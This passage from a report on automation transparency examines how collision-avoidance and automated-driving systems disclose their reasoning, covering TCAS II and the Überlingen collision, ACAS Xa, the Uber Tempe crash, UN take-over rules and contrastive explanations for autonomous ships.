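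As on the ship, the display does not show what the sensors have missed. Mueller and colleagues also point out that a pilot can see a symbol jump between measurements, but not how far the symbol is from the real aircraft. The alerts in their simulation added a buffer of about 560 feet to the 4,000-foot limit. If the radar placed the other aircraft 1,500 feet from its true position, a pilot who chose a heading at the very edge of a band could pass it at about 3,000 feet.

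Half of the pilots in the third simulation flew with sensor errors, which did not significantly affect losses of well clear. The researchers had matched these errors to the visible jumping of the symbol and not to its hidden displacement, which they thought computer simulations could test better. The result is therefore evidence only that pilots can cope with a jumping symbol. A designer could deal with some of the hidden error by widening the bands when the sensor data are poor, which would protect the pilot without the display having to explain the error.

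The software behind the bands can also be wrong. All the losses attributed to pilots using Omni Bands happened while the two aircraft were moving apart. The program was built on the assumption that such aircraft posed no threat, so it gave no alert when one of them entered the edge of the protected zone. With Stratway+, two pilots returned to their route too early, possibly because the software used a wrong assumption about how the aircraft turned. Pilots could not have discovered either assumption from the bands.

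Leaving the choice to the pilot also has risks. *Analyzing the Closed-Loop Performance of Detect-And-Avoid Systems* (2023) notes that DAIDALUS, a program that calculates such bands, does not coordinate the two aircraft, so both pilots might decide to climb.

Some pilots also prefer a more definite proposal. Stroeve, Tanevska and colleagues (2026), in *User Evaluation by Remote Pilots of Two Types of Detect-and-Avoid Systems*, compared the ACAS Xu bands with a display that proposed a route around the traffic. Of the remote pilots who tried both, 89 percent preferred the route, and they rated it higher for trust and competence. As with the seafarers' favourite layers, these preferences do not show which display is safer. Smith, Rorie and colleagues (2020), in *UAS Pilot Assessments of Display and Alerting*, had also collected pilots' assessments of an early version of ACAS Xu.

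Choosing also takes time, which matters most when little is left. In a smaller NASA test without radio calls, ten pilots took an average of 9.4 seconds to respond to corrective alerts, 7.4 seconds to respond to warnings, and 3.6 seconds to respond to a direct order from the last-seconds warning system that airliners carry. But that system cannot detect aircraft without transponders, so obeying it could steer a pilot into one. Shively and Fern report that some pilots did not comply, and warn that a pilot who sees such an aircraft on the traffic display may manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the order.

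## Airliners: collision warnings that give an order without reasons

Airliners carry a collision warning system called TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System). It works independently of the ground and backs up air traffic controllers and the pilots' own lookout. When a collision may be less than a minute away, TCAS II first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it orders a climb, a descent or some other change of vertical speed, without telling them why.

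### From radio signal to order

TCAS II sends radio interrogations to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to work out each one's distance, direction and altitude. The FAA's *AC 90-120* (2024), an advisory circular for airlines, gives TCAS II's normal range as 14 nautical miles or more. An aircraft whose transponder does not report altitude cannot trigger an order.

TCAS II estimates the time left until the closest point of approach from the distance and the closing speed. Two airliners flying head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute, so they are still more than 9 nautical miles apart 35 seconds before they would meet. The estimate works badly when one aircraft drifts slowly towards another, because the time looks long even when they are close. TCAS II therefore also reacts to distance, and at cruising altitude it can give an order when another aircraft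 comes within 1.1 nautical miles horizontally and 700 feet vertically.

The first alert is called a traffic advisory, and the order is called a resolution advisory. Both come earlier at higher altitudes, according to the FAA's figures.

| Altitude of one's own aircraft | Traffic advisory, before closest approach | Resolution advisory, before closest approach |
|---|---|---|
| 500–1,000 feet above ground | 20 seconds | None |
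| 1,000–2,350 feet above ground | 25 seconds | 15 seconds |
| 2,350–5,000 feet | 30 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 5,000–10,000 feet | 40 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 10,000–20,000 feet | 45 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Above 20,000 feet | 48 seconds | 35 seconds |

After a traffic advisory, pilots usually have 10 to 15 seconds to look for the other aircraft before the order comes. If the two aircraft are closing quickly vertically, the order may come without a traffic advisory.

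TCAS II chooses an order by projecting the other aircraft's path and comparing a climb with a descent. It picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the mildest manoeuvre that gives enough. It avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can, and never orders a turn.

When both aircraft have TCAS II, the two systems coordinate without involving either crew. The first system to identify the threat chooses a direction and transmits its choice to the other, which then rules out any order that would clash. If both choose at the same moment and their choices clash, the system with the higher transponder address reverses its order.

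### What the pilots see and hear

Suppose another aircraft is approaching from 300 feet below and climbing. On the traffic display it appears as a white or cyan diamond, with "-03" and an upward arrow beside it. When the system issues a traffic advisory, the diamond becomes an amber circle and a voice announces "Traffic, Traffic". The crew should look for the aircraft but not manoeuvre.

When TCAS II issues a resolution advisory, the circle becomes a red square and the voice announces "Climb, Climb". On the vertical speed dial, a red arc marks the speeds to avoid and a green arc marks the speed to fly, normally 1,500 feet a minute. The pilot must begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds. TCAS II may later strengthen or reverse the order, and the pilot then has 2.5 seconds to respond. Once the aircraft are far enough apart, the voice announces "Level Off, Level Off" or "Clear of Conflict".

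The pilots do not learn how close the two aircraft would have passed, why climbing was better than descending, how reliable the measurements are, or what TCAS II has ordered the other crew to do. A draft of the FAA circular *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* also stated that crews do not know whether time or distance triggered the order. In terms of van de Merwe's layers, pilots see the decision and some of the detected objects, but almost nothing of the analysis in between. The closest thing to an explanation is the word "Crossing" in orders such as "Climb, Crossing Climb", which means that the aircraft will pass through the other's altitude.

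Even the traffic display can mislead pilots, because its bearings are so rough that an aircraft converging at 90 degrees can appear to be converging at 45. The FAA therefore advises pilots not to manoeuvre based on the display alone.

Because the order comes without reasons, its wording matters a great deal. An earlier version of TCAS II used the order "Adjust Vertical Speed, Adjust", which always meant to reduce vertical speed. Some crews increased it instead and made the conflict worse. The current version, 7.1, fixed the misunderstanding by replacing this order with the more precise "Level Off, Level Off", without adding a reason.

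### Checking before and after the flight

A rough calculation shows how much less an airliner would climb if its pilot had to read an explanation first. Suppose it is flying level at 8,000 feet when it receives an order to climb, 25 seconds before its closest approach to another aircraft. If the pilot responds after 5 seconds, with the acceleration that the FAA assumes, the airliner gains about 460 feet by then. If the pilot first spends 10 seconds reading the explanation, it gains only about 210 feet.

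The pilot could do little with the explanation. To check it, the pilot would need a second source of information, and at night or in cloud there may be none. The view from the window is unreliable too, because a heavy aircraft flying slowly with its nose up may be climbing, level or descending. The FAA accepts that crews may have no time to work out whether an order is false.

The pilot's task during an encounter is to comply, so the checking happens before and after it. Engineers test the logic before it enters service, regulators approve the equipment, and airlines train crews to react instinctively. The FAA also asks crews to report suspicious orders after an encounter so that investigators can look for a fault.

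TCAS II does give wrong orders, though rarely. It may calculate that another aircraft is much closer than it is, or track its own aircraft as a threat. The argument for obeying regardless is that obeying a false order usually takes an aircraft only a few hundred feet from its assigned altitude, while ignoring a correct one may end in a collision. Doing the opposite of a correct order is worse still, because the other aircraft may be following an order coordinated with it.

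Pilots can refuse an order that would endanger the flight, or disregard one if they are certain that they have seen the right aircraft and that it poses no danger. Warnings of a stall, windshear or high ground also take priority over these orders. These exceptions mostly depend on information available to the pilot but not to TCAS II.

### Two orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels were approaching each other at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Zurich air traffic control was handling both. The BFU, Germany's air accident investigator, reconstructed what followed in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), using the flight recorders, data stored by the collision warning system (TCAS), and radio and radar recordings.

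The controller noticed the conflict late and instructed the Tupolev to descend. TCAS then ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilots obeyed TCAS, but the Tupolev's crew kept descending, as the controller had instructed.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS announces "traffic, traffic" in the Boeing |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend |
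| 34 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and begins to descend |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report their "TCAS descent" to Zurich |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

In the Tupolev, one crew member pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb. Another replied that the controller was guiding them down. They had two conflicting orders and no reason for either, so they had to decide which source to believe. TCAS was the better source to follow because it had coordinated its order with the Boeing's system, and the controller had not. But TCAS does not show a crew what order the other aircraft has received.

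This is probably the strongest argument for adding a few words to the order. A message that the Boeing was also descending on a TCAS order might have shown the Tupolev's crew the danger at once. A firm rule that TCAS overrides the controller could have had the same effect without giving the crew anything extra to read. The BFU found that the rules at the time were incomplete, not standardised and partly contradictory, and named this as a systemic cause. The FAA circular now states that a TCAS order takes precedence over any controller's instruction.

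The controller did not know about the TCAS orders either. TCAS did not send them to Zurich, and the Boeing's crew did not report theirs until 23 seconds after receiving it. The controller was also working alone. The BFU found that the company's management had for years tolerated one controller resting during quiet nights while the other worked.

### Should controllers see the orders?

The proposed remedy is RA downlink, an automatic message that displays a resolution advisory on the controller's screen. According to *RA Downlink*, Danish investigators suggested considering something similar in 2001, after an incident in Copenhagen, and the BFU recommended developing RA downlink after the later collision at Überlingen. EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental body that coordinates European air traffic management, began a feasibility study in 2003.

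The first argument for alerting controllers automatically is that pilots' radio reports are unreliable. *Feasibility of ACAS RA Downlink Study (FARADS) Project* describes them as sometimes delayed, missing or incomplete, and FlightGlobal notes that pilots often have no time to make them. At Überlingen, an automatic message could have reached the controller up to about 20 seconds before the Boeing's report. The controller would still have had to notice it, understand it and call the Tupolev, but would have had some chance of withdrawing the instruction to descend.

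Two experiments gave some support to showing controllers the orders that TCAS gives pilots. In the first, described in EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009), 30 controllers from ten European centres tried a simplified display of the orders in November 2003, and most saw clear benefits. In the second, RADE-2A, EUROCONTROL observed controllers contradicting TCAS only when the orders were not sent to their screens. When controllers could see the orders, they also remembered more about events caused by a pilot's or controller's error. The experiment found no evidence that they fixated on the two aircraft and neglected the rest of their traffic, which had been one of the main fears.

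Others were more cautious. Participants at a meeting in Brussels, summarised in EUROCONTROL's *RA Downlink Workshop Report 2006*, accepted that there was a benefit but also saw potential problems. Brooker, in *Thinking about downlink of resolution advisories from airborne collision avoidance systems*, argued for keeping any display as simple as safety allows and for judging its benefits and disadvantages against reports of real near misses.

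An automatic message to controllers could make it unclear who is responsible for separating the aircraft. Under the FAA's guidance, controllers stop being responsible for separating an aircraft once its crew have reported an order and begun to follow it. The message could arrive before the pilot had done anything, so someone would have to decide who was responsible in the meantime. The message also shows what TCAS has ordered, not what the pilot is doing. A controller who sees "climb" and moves a third aircraft out of the way could make matters worse if the pilot then descends. This second problem matters less if the display is used only to stop the controller from issuing new instructions to the aircraft involved.

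The question remains open. EUROCONTROL's study found downlink technically feasible but lacked the data to quantify its benefits. *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink on the controller* (2014), from the SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, reports that later simulations in Langen, Germany, gave no conclusive result on the best procedure, the effect on safety or the design of the display. The simulators could not reproduce authentic orders. In the United States, controllers still learn of an order only if the crew tell them, according to the FAA's 2024 circular.

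### How often pilots obey

The lack of reasons matters mainly because pilots do not always comply. *What's going on up there?*, by Drozdowski and Michalski, used radar data from nine million flight hours and found that pilots followed 38 percent of the orders. In 58 percent of cases, they did not follow the order or flew in the opposite direction. IFATCA, the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, puts the share flown in the opposite direction at 34 percent.

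Some of these pilots obeyed the order, but late. Pilots were following markedly more of the orders correctly 12 seconds after receiving them, although they were still flying almost a third incorrectly. Twelve seconds is more than twice the time the FAA allows for a response, and at low altitude it is most of the warning time.

*Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data* notes that the radar study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Radar cannot show whether a pilot had seen the other aircraft and had good reason to disregard the order. The FAA mentions pilots' reluctance to leave an assigned altitude and their fear of having to answer for it later. It also warns that pilots may dismiss an order as a nuisance, or look at the wrong aircraft and conclude there is no danger.

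Training is another likely cause. *TCAS RA Survey* covered pilots who had been involved in cases of non-compliance, and about 5 percent of them reported no TCAS training in the previous five years. Training included the less common orders, such as a crossing climb, only about 30 percent of the time. These are the orders a pilot is most likely to think are wrong, since they send the aircraft through the other aircraft's altitude.

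Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that their training programme improved compliance, but they found no significant effect from their changes to the traffic display. Other changes to the display might still help, but the evidence so far favours training over more information. On average, pilots in the experiment complied for 96.6 percent of the time that an order was active, but they complied fully in only 68 percent of runs. A strict measure can therefore make pilots who mostly comply look much less compliant, so the radar figures should also be read with care.

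### Orders from a table

A new family of systems, ACAS X, chooses its orders differently. The FAA now allows the airliner version, ACAS Xa, in US airspace. Europe had not approved it as of EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2021). AVweb's *FAA Advisory Circular Opens The Door For TCAS Upgrade* reports that ACAS Xa is not mandatory and should come into use over the next few years.

TCAS II projects a path for the other aircraft and applies fixed thresholds to it. ACAS Xa allows for many possible positions and speeds, because its sensors are imperfect, and for uncertainty about what the other pilot will do. Its designers give each undesirable event a cost, which is very high for a collision and much lower for an unnecessary order. A computer then works out in advance which action has the lowest expected cost in each situation. In simplified form, the calculation is:

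J(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min J(s′, a′)

Here s is the present situation and a is an action, such as ordering a climb or giving no order. C is the immediate cost of the action, and P is the probability that it leads to a new situation s′. The last term is the cost of making the best choice, a′, from s′. The computer starts at the closest point of approach, works backwards and stores the results in a table. In flight, ACAS Xa looks up these results and combines them with further costs that it calculates on board.

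Suppose, with invented numbers, that ACAS Xa assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a collision and 10 to an order. At first, the chance of a collision is 1 in 2,000 without an order and 1 in 10,000 with an order to climb. The expected penalty is 5 without an order and 11 with the climb, so ACAS Xa stays silent. A few seconds later, the chance of a collision is 1 in 100 without an order, 1 in 1,000 with a climb and 1 in 500 with a descent. The expected penalties are now 100, 20 and 30, so it orders a climb.

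It is hard to say what would count as a reason for the ACAS Xa order. TCAS II could in principle report that the other aircraft would pass 200 feet below in 25 seconds and that climbing gave more room than descending. The accurate reason for the ACAS Xa order is that 20 is less than 30 and 100. Each of these numbers summarises many possible futures and the designers' judgement of how bad an unnecessary order is, which no pilot could check in flight. A sentence such as "the other aircraft is climbing towards you" would be easy to read, but it might leave out the factor that decided the order, such as uncertainty about the other aircraft's altitude.

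Engineers on the ground can ask more useful questions, such as whether the penalties in the model are sensible, whether real aircraft behave as modelled, and whether any of the orders in the table are bad. This kind of explanation is for the people who approve the system, who have months to study it.

Pilots should notice that ACAS Xa gives fewer orders than TCAS II. The FAA says that it filters out many low-risk cases while reducing the risk of collision just as well. The two systems' displays and spoken orders are almost the same. Fewer needless orders could make the remaining ones more credible, which is the main reason to expect pilots to accept ACAS Xa.

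Pilots may not accept the timing of ACAS Xa's orders. The system may give no order in an encounter where an experienced pilot expects one, and the pilot may then decide to manoeuvre anyway. Remote pilots' opinions of ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, are weak evidence of how airline crews would respond, since those crews have seconds to follow a spoken order. A fair test for airline crews would include encounters in which ACAS Xa gives no order but its predecessor would have.

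### When the autopilot obeys

On some airliners, the autopilot can now carry out the order. Airbus's AP/FD TCAS function links the orders to the autopilot and to the flight director, which shows a pilot how to fly a manoeuvre by hand. A second function reduces the number of orders in crowded airspace. Airbus presents both as responses to pilots not following orders reliably.

The FAA notes that automatic systems may respond faster than a pilot but accelerate more gently. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiment, automation increased the share of runs with full compliance but greatly reduced compliance during crossing climbs. Pilots may have taken over and stopped the climb when they saw their aircraft heading for the other aircraft's altitude.

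The pilot now supervises the manoeuvre instead of flying it. The FAA advises pilots to watch the autopilot closely and to take over if it does not reach the ordered vertical speed. They can check the speed at a glance by looking for the needle in the green arc, but they cannot tell from the needle whether the order is right.

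## Automated cars: the Tempe crash and requests to take over

A pilot who receives an order to avoid a collision has only seconds to act, but usually hears it in time. The supervisor of an automated car may have even less time and get no useful warning. This happened on the night of 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, when an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road.

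Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with an experimental system that steered, accelerated and braked by itself on routes mapped in advance. One operator sat in the driver's seat. She had to watch the road and the system, keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and take over in an emergency. She also had to record unusual events on a tablet. The system did not need her approval, so the car kept driving if she did nothing.

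### The last six seconds

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), using data from the driving system and the tablet, and video from cameras facing the road and the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of the pedestrian | Predicted path | Other events |
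|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Not yet detected | None | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | The car comes out of a curve |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between standing still and along the next lane | |
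| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | The software plans to steer around the object |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The software detects an emergency and holds back braking |
| 1 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The first alert sounds |
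| 0.02 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | The operator takes the wheel |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph, and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, the software discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object, so it could not work out which way she was moving. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane, so it kept predicting that she would stay out of the car's way. Even the right classification might not have been enough, because the software could predict a crossing outside a crosswalk only from the movements of someone it had consistently tracked as a pedestrian.

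By the time the software predicted a collision, preventing it would have taken harder braking than Uber's limit of 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. In such an emergency, the software held back braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber had introduced this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent and unnecessary manoeuvres.

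The operator got no signal when the delay began. When the delay ended, the software would brake as hard as its limit allowed only if this could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. It no longer could, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

### What the operator could have used

The software tracked an object for 5.6 seconds before the crash and predicted a collision for the last 1.2 seconds, but the operator heard an alert only in the last 0.2 seconds. The tablet showed the route and the car's movement, but nothing that required her to respond.

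Alerting the operator as soon as the software predicted the collision would have given her one more second. By a rough calculation, the car was then about 73 feet from the point of impact and needed 68 feet to stop under maximum braking. To stop in time, she would have had to react in less than a tenth of a second. A very quick response might still have reduced the speed of the impact.

A useful warning would have had to come before the software predicted a collision. The changing classifications were an earlier sign of trouble, beginning more than 5 seconds before the impact. A sound meaning "unidentified object ahead" might have made the operator look up with several seconds left to react. But if classifications often change in city traffic, the sound would be almost constant and operators would learn to ignore it.

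The Volvo's factory-fitted safety systems could have given an earlier warning, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its own system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, the factory system gave a warning 2.5 seconds before the impact. The operator would have had to start braking within about 1.3 seconds of that warning to stop in time.

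The same system would have braked automatically 1.4 seconds before the impact. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, and this braking alone prevented the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are optimistic because Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but they still suggest that automatic braking would have been more useful than any message to the operator.

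### An operator who was not watching

A more informative display does little to help an operator who isn't looking at it. The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. On the first lap of the route, she looked down for 26.5 continuous seconds on the same stretch of road.

The operator could have seen the pedestrian without a display. Streetlights lit the road, and in a later test a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague dressed like the pedestrian from 637 feet away. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice the pedestrian and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash.

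This is a strong objection to relying on information that the operator has to read, but a weaker objection to relying on sound. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system had alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control 3 seconds later. One response is little to go on, but if she had reacted as quickly to a hazard warning, she could have stopped the car with just over 4 seconds' notice. When Uber later tested its revised software in a simulation of the crash, the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the impact. It also braked by itself, so it would not have needed her to react.

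The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause of the crash. It also called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that rarely fails. She had completed the route 73 times in automated mode, so the automation conundrum may have contributed.

Uber had a camera facing the operator but rarely reviewed the video. In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones. It dismissed nine of them and retrained the others. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash.

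About five months earlier, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. That person had recorded unusual events on a laptop, and Uber reasoned that a new tablet made the job simple enough for the operator to do alone. The NTSB objected that the operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. A second person might also have spotted the pedestrian or reminded the operator to put her phone away.

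The NTSB traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber's test division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager responsible only for safety. The NTSB recommended that the company finish setting up a safety management system, with regular risk assessments and checks that the precautions were working. The NTSB also listed the pedestrian's impairment by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing among the contributing factors.

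When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited the speed to 25 mph and kept the Volvo's safety systems on. Uber's own software no longer held back emergency braking. A new camera system alerted operators who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor at the company, so the car now provided information about the operator's attention as well as its own operation.

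### Ten seconds to take over

Uber's operator was supposed to watch the road continuously. UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep themselves in lane without constant supervision, so the driver can do something else until the car asks them to take over, though national traffic laws may limit what. The regulation has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record (2020).

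The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) allows the system to drive at up to 130 km/h, whereas the original text limited it to 60 km/h. The system may operate only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, so it would not have been allowed on the road in Tempe.

The regulation's term for a request to take over is "transition demand". The demand must combine a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and it must include a picture of hands and a steering wheel. Explanatory text is optional.

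| Time after the demand begins | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Signal to the driver, stop any film or other non-driving activity on its screens, and keep driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Make the signal more insistent and, if moving, add a vibration or other warning that the driver can feel |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not responded, begin slowing to a stop with the hazard lights on |
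| After stopping | Switch the system off and stay stopped until the driver acts |

The car is designed to stop where the risk is lowest. This may be a hard shoulder if the car can change lanes safely, or otherwise its own lane. A severe fault may force it to begin stopping immediately, without waiting 10 seconds.

For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the car must make the demand early enough to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. At a steady 130 km/h, it covers about 360 metres in 10 seconds. It then needs about 160 metres to stop when braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for this manoeuvre. The demand must therefore come more than half a kilometre before the exit.

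An unexpected obstacle may allow much less time. The regulation requires the sensors of a car travelling at 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead, a distance the car covers in about 4 seconds. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake as hard as necessary or steer away without waiting for the driver, whereas Uber's system relied on the operator in this situation.

The car must also check that the driver is available to take over. It must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise, it gives a warning, followed by a transition demand if the warning continues for 15 seconds. If the driver responds to a demand only by taking hold of the wheel, the car does not hand over control until it has confirmed that the driver is paying attention, for example that they are looking at the road.

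The car must show the driver any failure that prevents it from meeting the regulation, but it does not have to explain every request to take over. A data recorder stores the reason for the request, such as a planned event, an unplanned event or an unfastened seat belt. As with an airliner's collision-avoidance orders, this lets investigators check the reasons later without giving the driver more to read at the time.

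### How quickly drivers respond

Whether 10 seconds is enough depends on what the driver was doing and how well they drive after taking over. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The average take-over time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds.

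Drivers took longer to take over if they were holding a device or doing a visual task. They responded faster in urgent situations, after an earlier take-over in the same experiment, and when the request included sound or vibration. The Tempe operator's 3-second response to the earlier alert was therefore fairly ordinary.

The average take-over time suggests that many drivers would respond within the 4 seconds the regulation allows before the signal must become stronger. But a safe limit has to allow for slow drivers, and take-over times varied more in conditions with longer averages. A fast response is also not necessarily a good one, because a driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic.

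*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* (Weaver and DeLucia, 2022) covered 51 experiments and looked at the quality of take-overs as well as their speed. Drivers did worse if they had been busy with another task, especially one that made similar demands to driving. The evidence that less time led to worse take-overs was weak. The forms of extra information that researchers had tested during take-overs did not affect performance. This supports the UN's decision to require a simple instruction, although a better-designed explanation might still help.

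### Saying what the car is doing, or why

Explanations may be more useful to someone who is still driving. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) tested 64 people in a simulator of a car that could brake by itself. Before it braked, some participants heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some both and some neither.

Participants who heard only what the car was doing drove poorly. Those who heard only why it was doing it drove better, and drivers preferred this message. Hearing both led to the safest driving but also to more negative feelings, so a designer who chose the message for drivers' comfort would have rejected the safest version.

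A driver can feel the car braking, so a message saying so may add little, whereas "Obstacle ahead" directs attention to the road. The combined message gave drivers more to take in, which may explain their discomfort. About 16 people heard each version, too few to establish how large these effects are. The participants were also still steering and could use the reason for braking at once, unlike someone watching a film when a transition demand arrives.

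Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019) studied the timing of explanations in *Look Who's Talking Now*, using a simulated automated car and 32 participants. The car explained its action beforehand, explained it afterwards, gave no explanation, or let the participant approve or reject the action. Explanations given beforehand were associated with higher trust and a stronger preference for the car, but made no difference to anxiety or mental workload. The experiment did not repeat Koo and colleagues' comparison of "what" and "why", so it does not test their main result, but it suggests that the timing of an explanation matters as well as its content.

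### The new UN rules

In June 2026, a UN vehicle standards forum approved rules for a much wider range of automated vehicles, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules include a draft Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems. The United Nations (2026) notified the countries concerned on 30 July that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. It therefore cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027.

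The draft covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft relies more on the manufacturer's safety management, a reasoned case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring of vehicles in use than on pass-or-fail tests. This approach addresses organisational weaknesses like those the NTSB found at Uber. It could also let manufacturers adapt disclosure to the vehicle, but an approval authority would then have to judge whether their evidence is sufficient.

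The information needed also depends on who receives it. Someone in the car can look through the windscreen, but a remote assistant relies on what the vehicle sends and may first need to find out where the vehicle is and why it has stopped. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes separate draft guidance on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to provide. A revised version is due in September 2026.

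## Systems that choose what to disclose at each moment

In most of the cases so far, designers decided in advance what the display would show. A navigator in open water and one in a crowded strait would see the same kinds of information, but only the one in open water would have time to read it all.

A system could instead vary what it discloses while it is running. It could pick out the most telling reason for its plan, give reasons only when the supervisor asks, or adjust the amount of information to how busy the supervisor seems. Saghafian, Vatn and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems*, analysed 14 empirical papers and found a shift in emphasis from constant high transparency towards displays that adapt to the person. This shift in design thinking does not show that adaptive displays work better.

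### Naming one reason

People who ask why something is happening often have an alternative in mind. A navigator who asks why the ship is turning to starboard may want to know why it isn't slowing down instead. Contrastive explanations answer such questions by comparing the system's planned action with an alternative. Jose and colleagues developed a way to generate these explanations for ships that avoid collisions automatically.

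Their method relies on how the ship's planner works. The planner generates many possible paths by changing the autopilot's course and speed, predicts where each would lead, and gives each path seven costs. These include the risk of collision, breaches of the COLREGs and departures from the autopilot's course and speed. It then picks the path p* with the lowest total:

total cost of a path: φ(p) = f₁(p) + f₂(p) + … + f₇(p)

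chosen path: p* = the path p with the smallest φ(p)

To explain the choice, the program compares p* with an alternative, p′. It looks for the cost on which the chosen path improves most:

reason given: the cost f for which f(p*) − f(p′) is most negative

In an invented example with three costs and two paths, another ship is approaching head-on. The planner has chosen to turn to starboard, and the supervisor wonders about turning to port.

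| Cost | Starboard turn (chosen) | Port turn | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 10 | 25 | −15 |
| Breach of the COLREGs | 0 | 20 | −20 |
| Departure from the route | 12 | 8 | +4 |
| Total | 22 | 53 | −31 |

The largest improvement is 20 points, so the explanation is that a port turn would break a rule. The program fills in a sentence with a related fact, such as the number of the rule or, for the risk of collision, the closest point of approach. It does not display the points, which would mean little to a navigator.

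The program can always find a reason, because a path with a lower total must score lower on at least one criterion. But it never mentions the criteria on which the alternative is better, such as the shorter detour here. It also leaves out the chosen path's smaller advantages, which can matter. Without the rule, the starboard turn would still have the lower total, 22 points against 33, because it carries less risk of collision. A supervisor who knows only about the rule might agree by radio with the other ship to pass on the opposite side, without realising that a port turn is also riskier.

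The explanation would also stay the same if the planner had missed a fishing boat that should have added 60 penalty points to the starboard turn, making the port turn much better than the starboard one.

Each explanation in the trial compared the chosen path with the original route and with one other manoeuvre, such as a port turn or a reduction in speed. The program used the version of that manoeuvre with the lowest total cost, so that the chosen path was not compared with an unreasonably bad alternative. It also simulated the encounter ahead of time and showed the explanation before the ship was due to turn.

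### Four officers and four encounters

Jose and colleagues tested the explanations with four experienced officers, in sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. The officers watched videos of four encounters and decided each time whether to accept the proposed manoeuvre or take over. They could pause and rewind the videos, so the study did not measure how quickly they would respond at sea.

The officers generally rated the explanations as useful for supervising the ship and for understanding the planner's reasoning. They were less sure that the information was enough to base a decision on. Their answers also suggested that the explanations added to their workload. One officer paid little attention to the explanations in the first encounter, which involved only one other ship, because the planned track was clear enough. Another thought the explanations could shorten reaction times in complex encounters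 with several ships.

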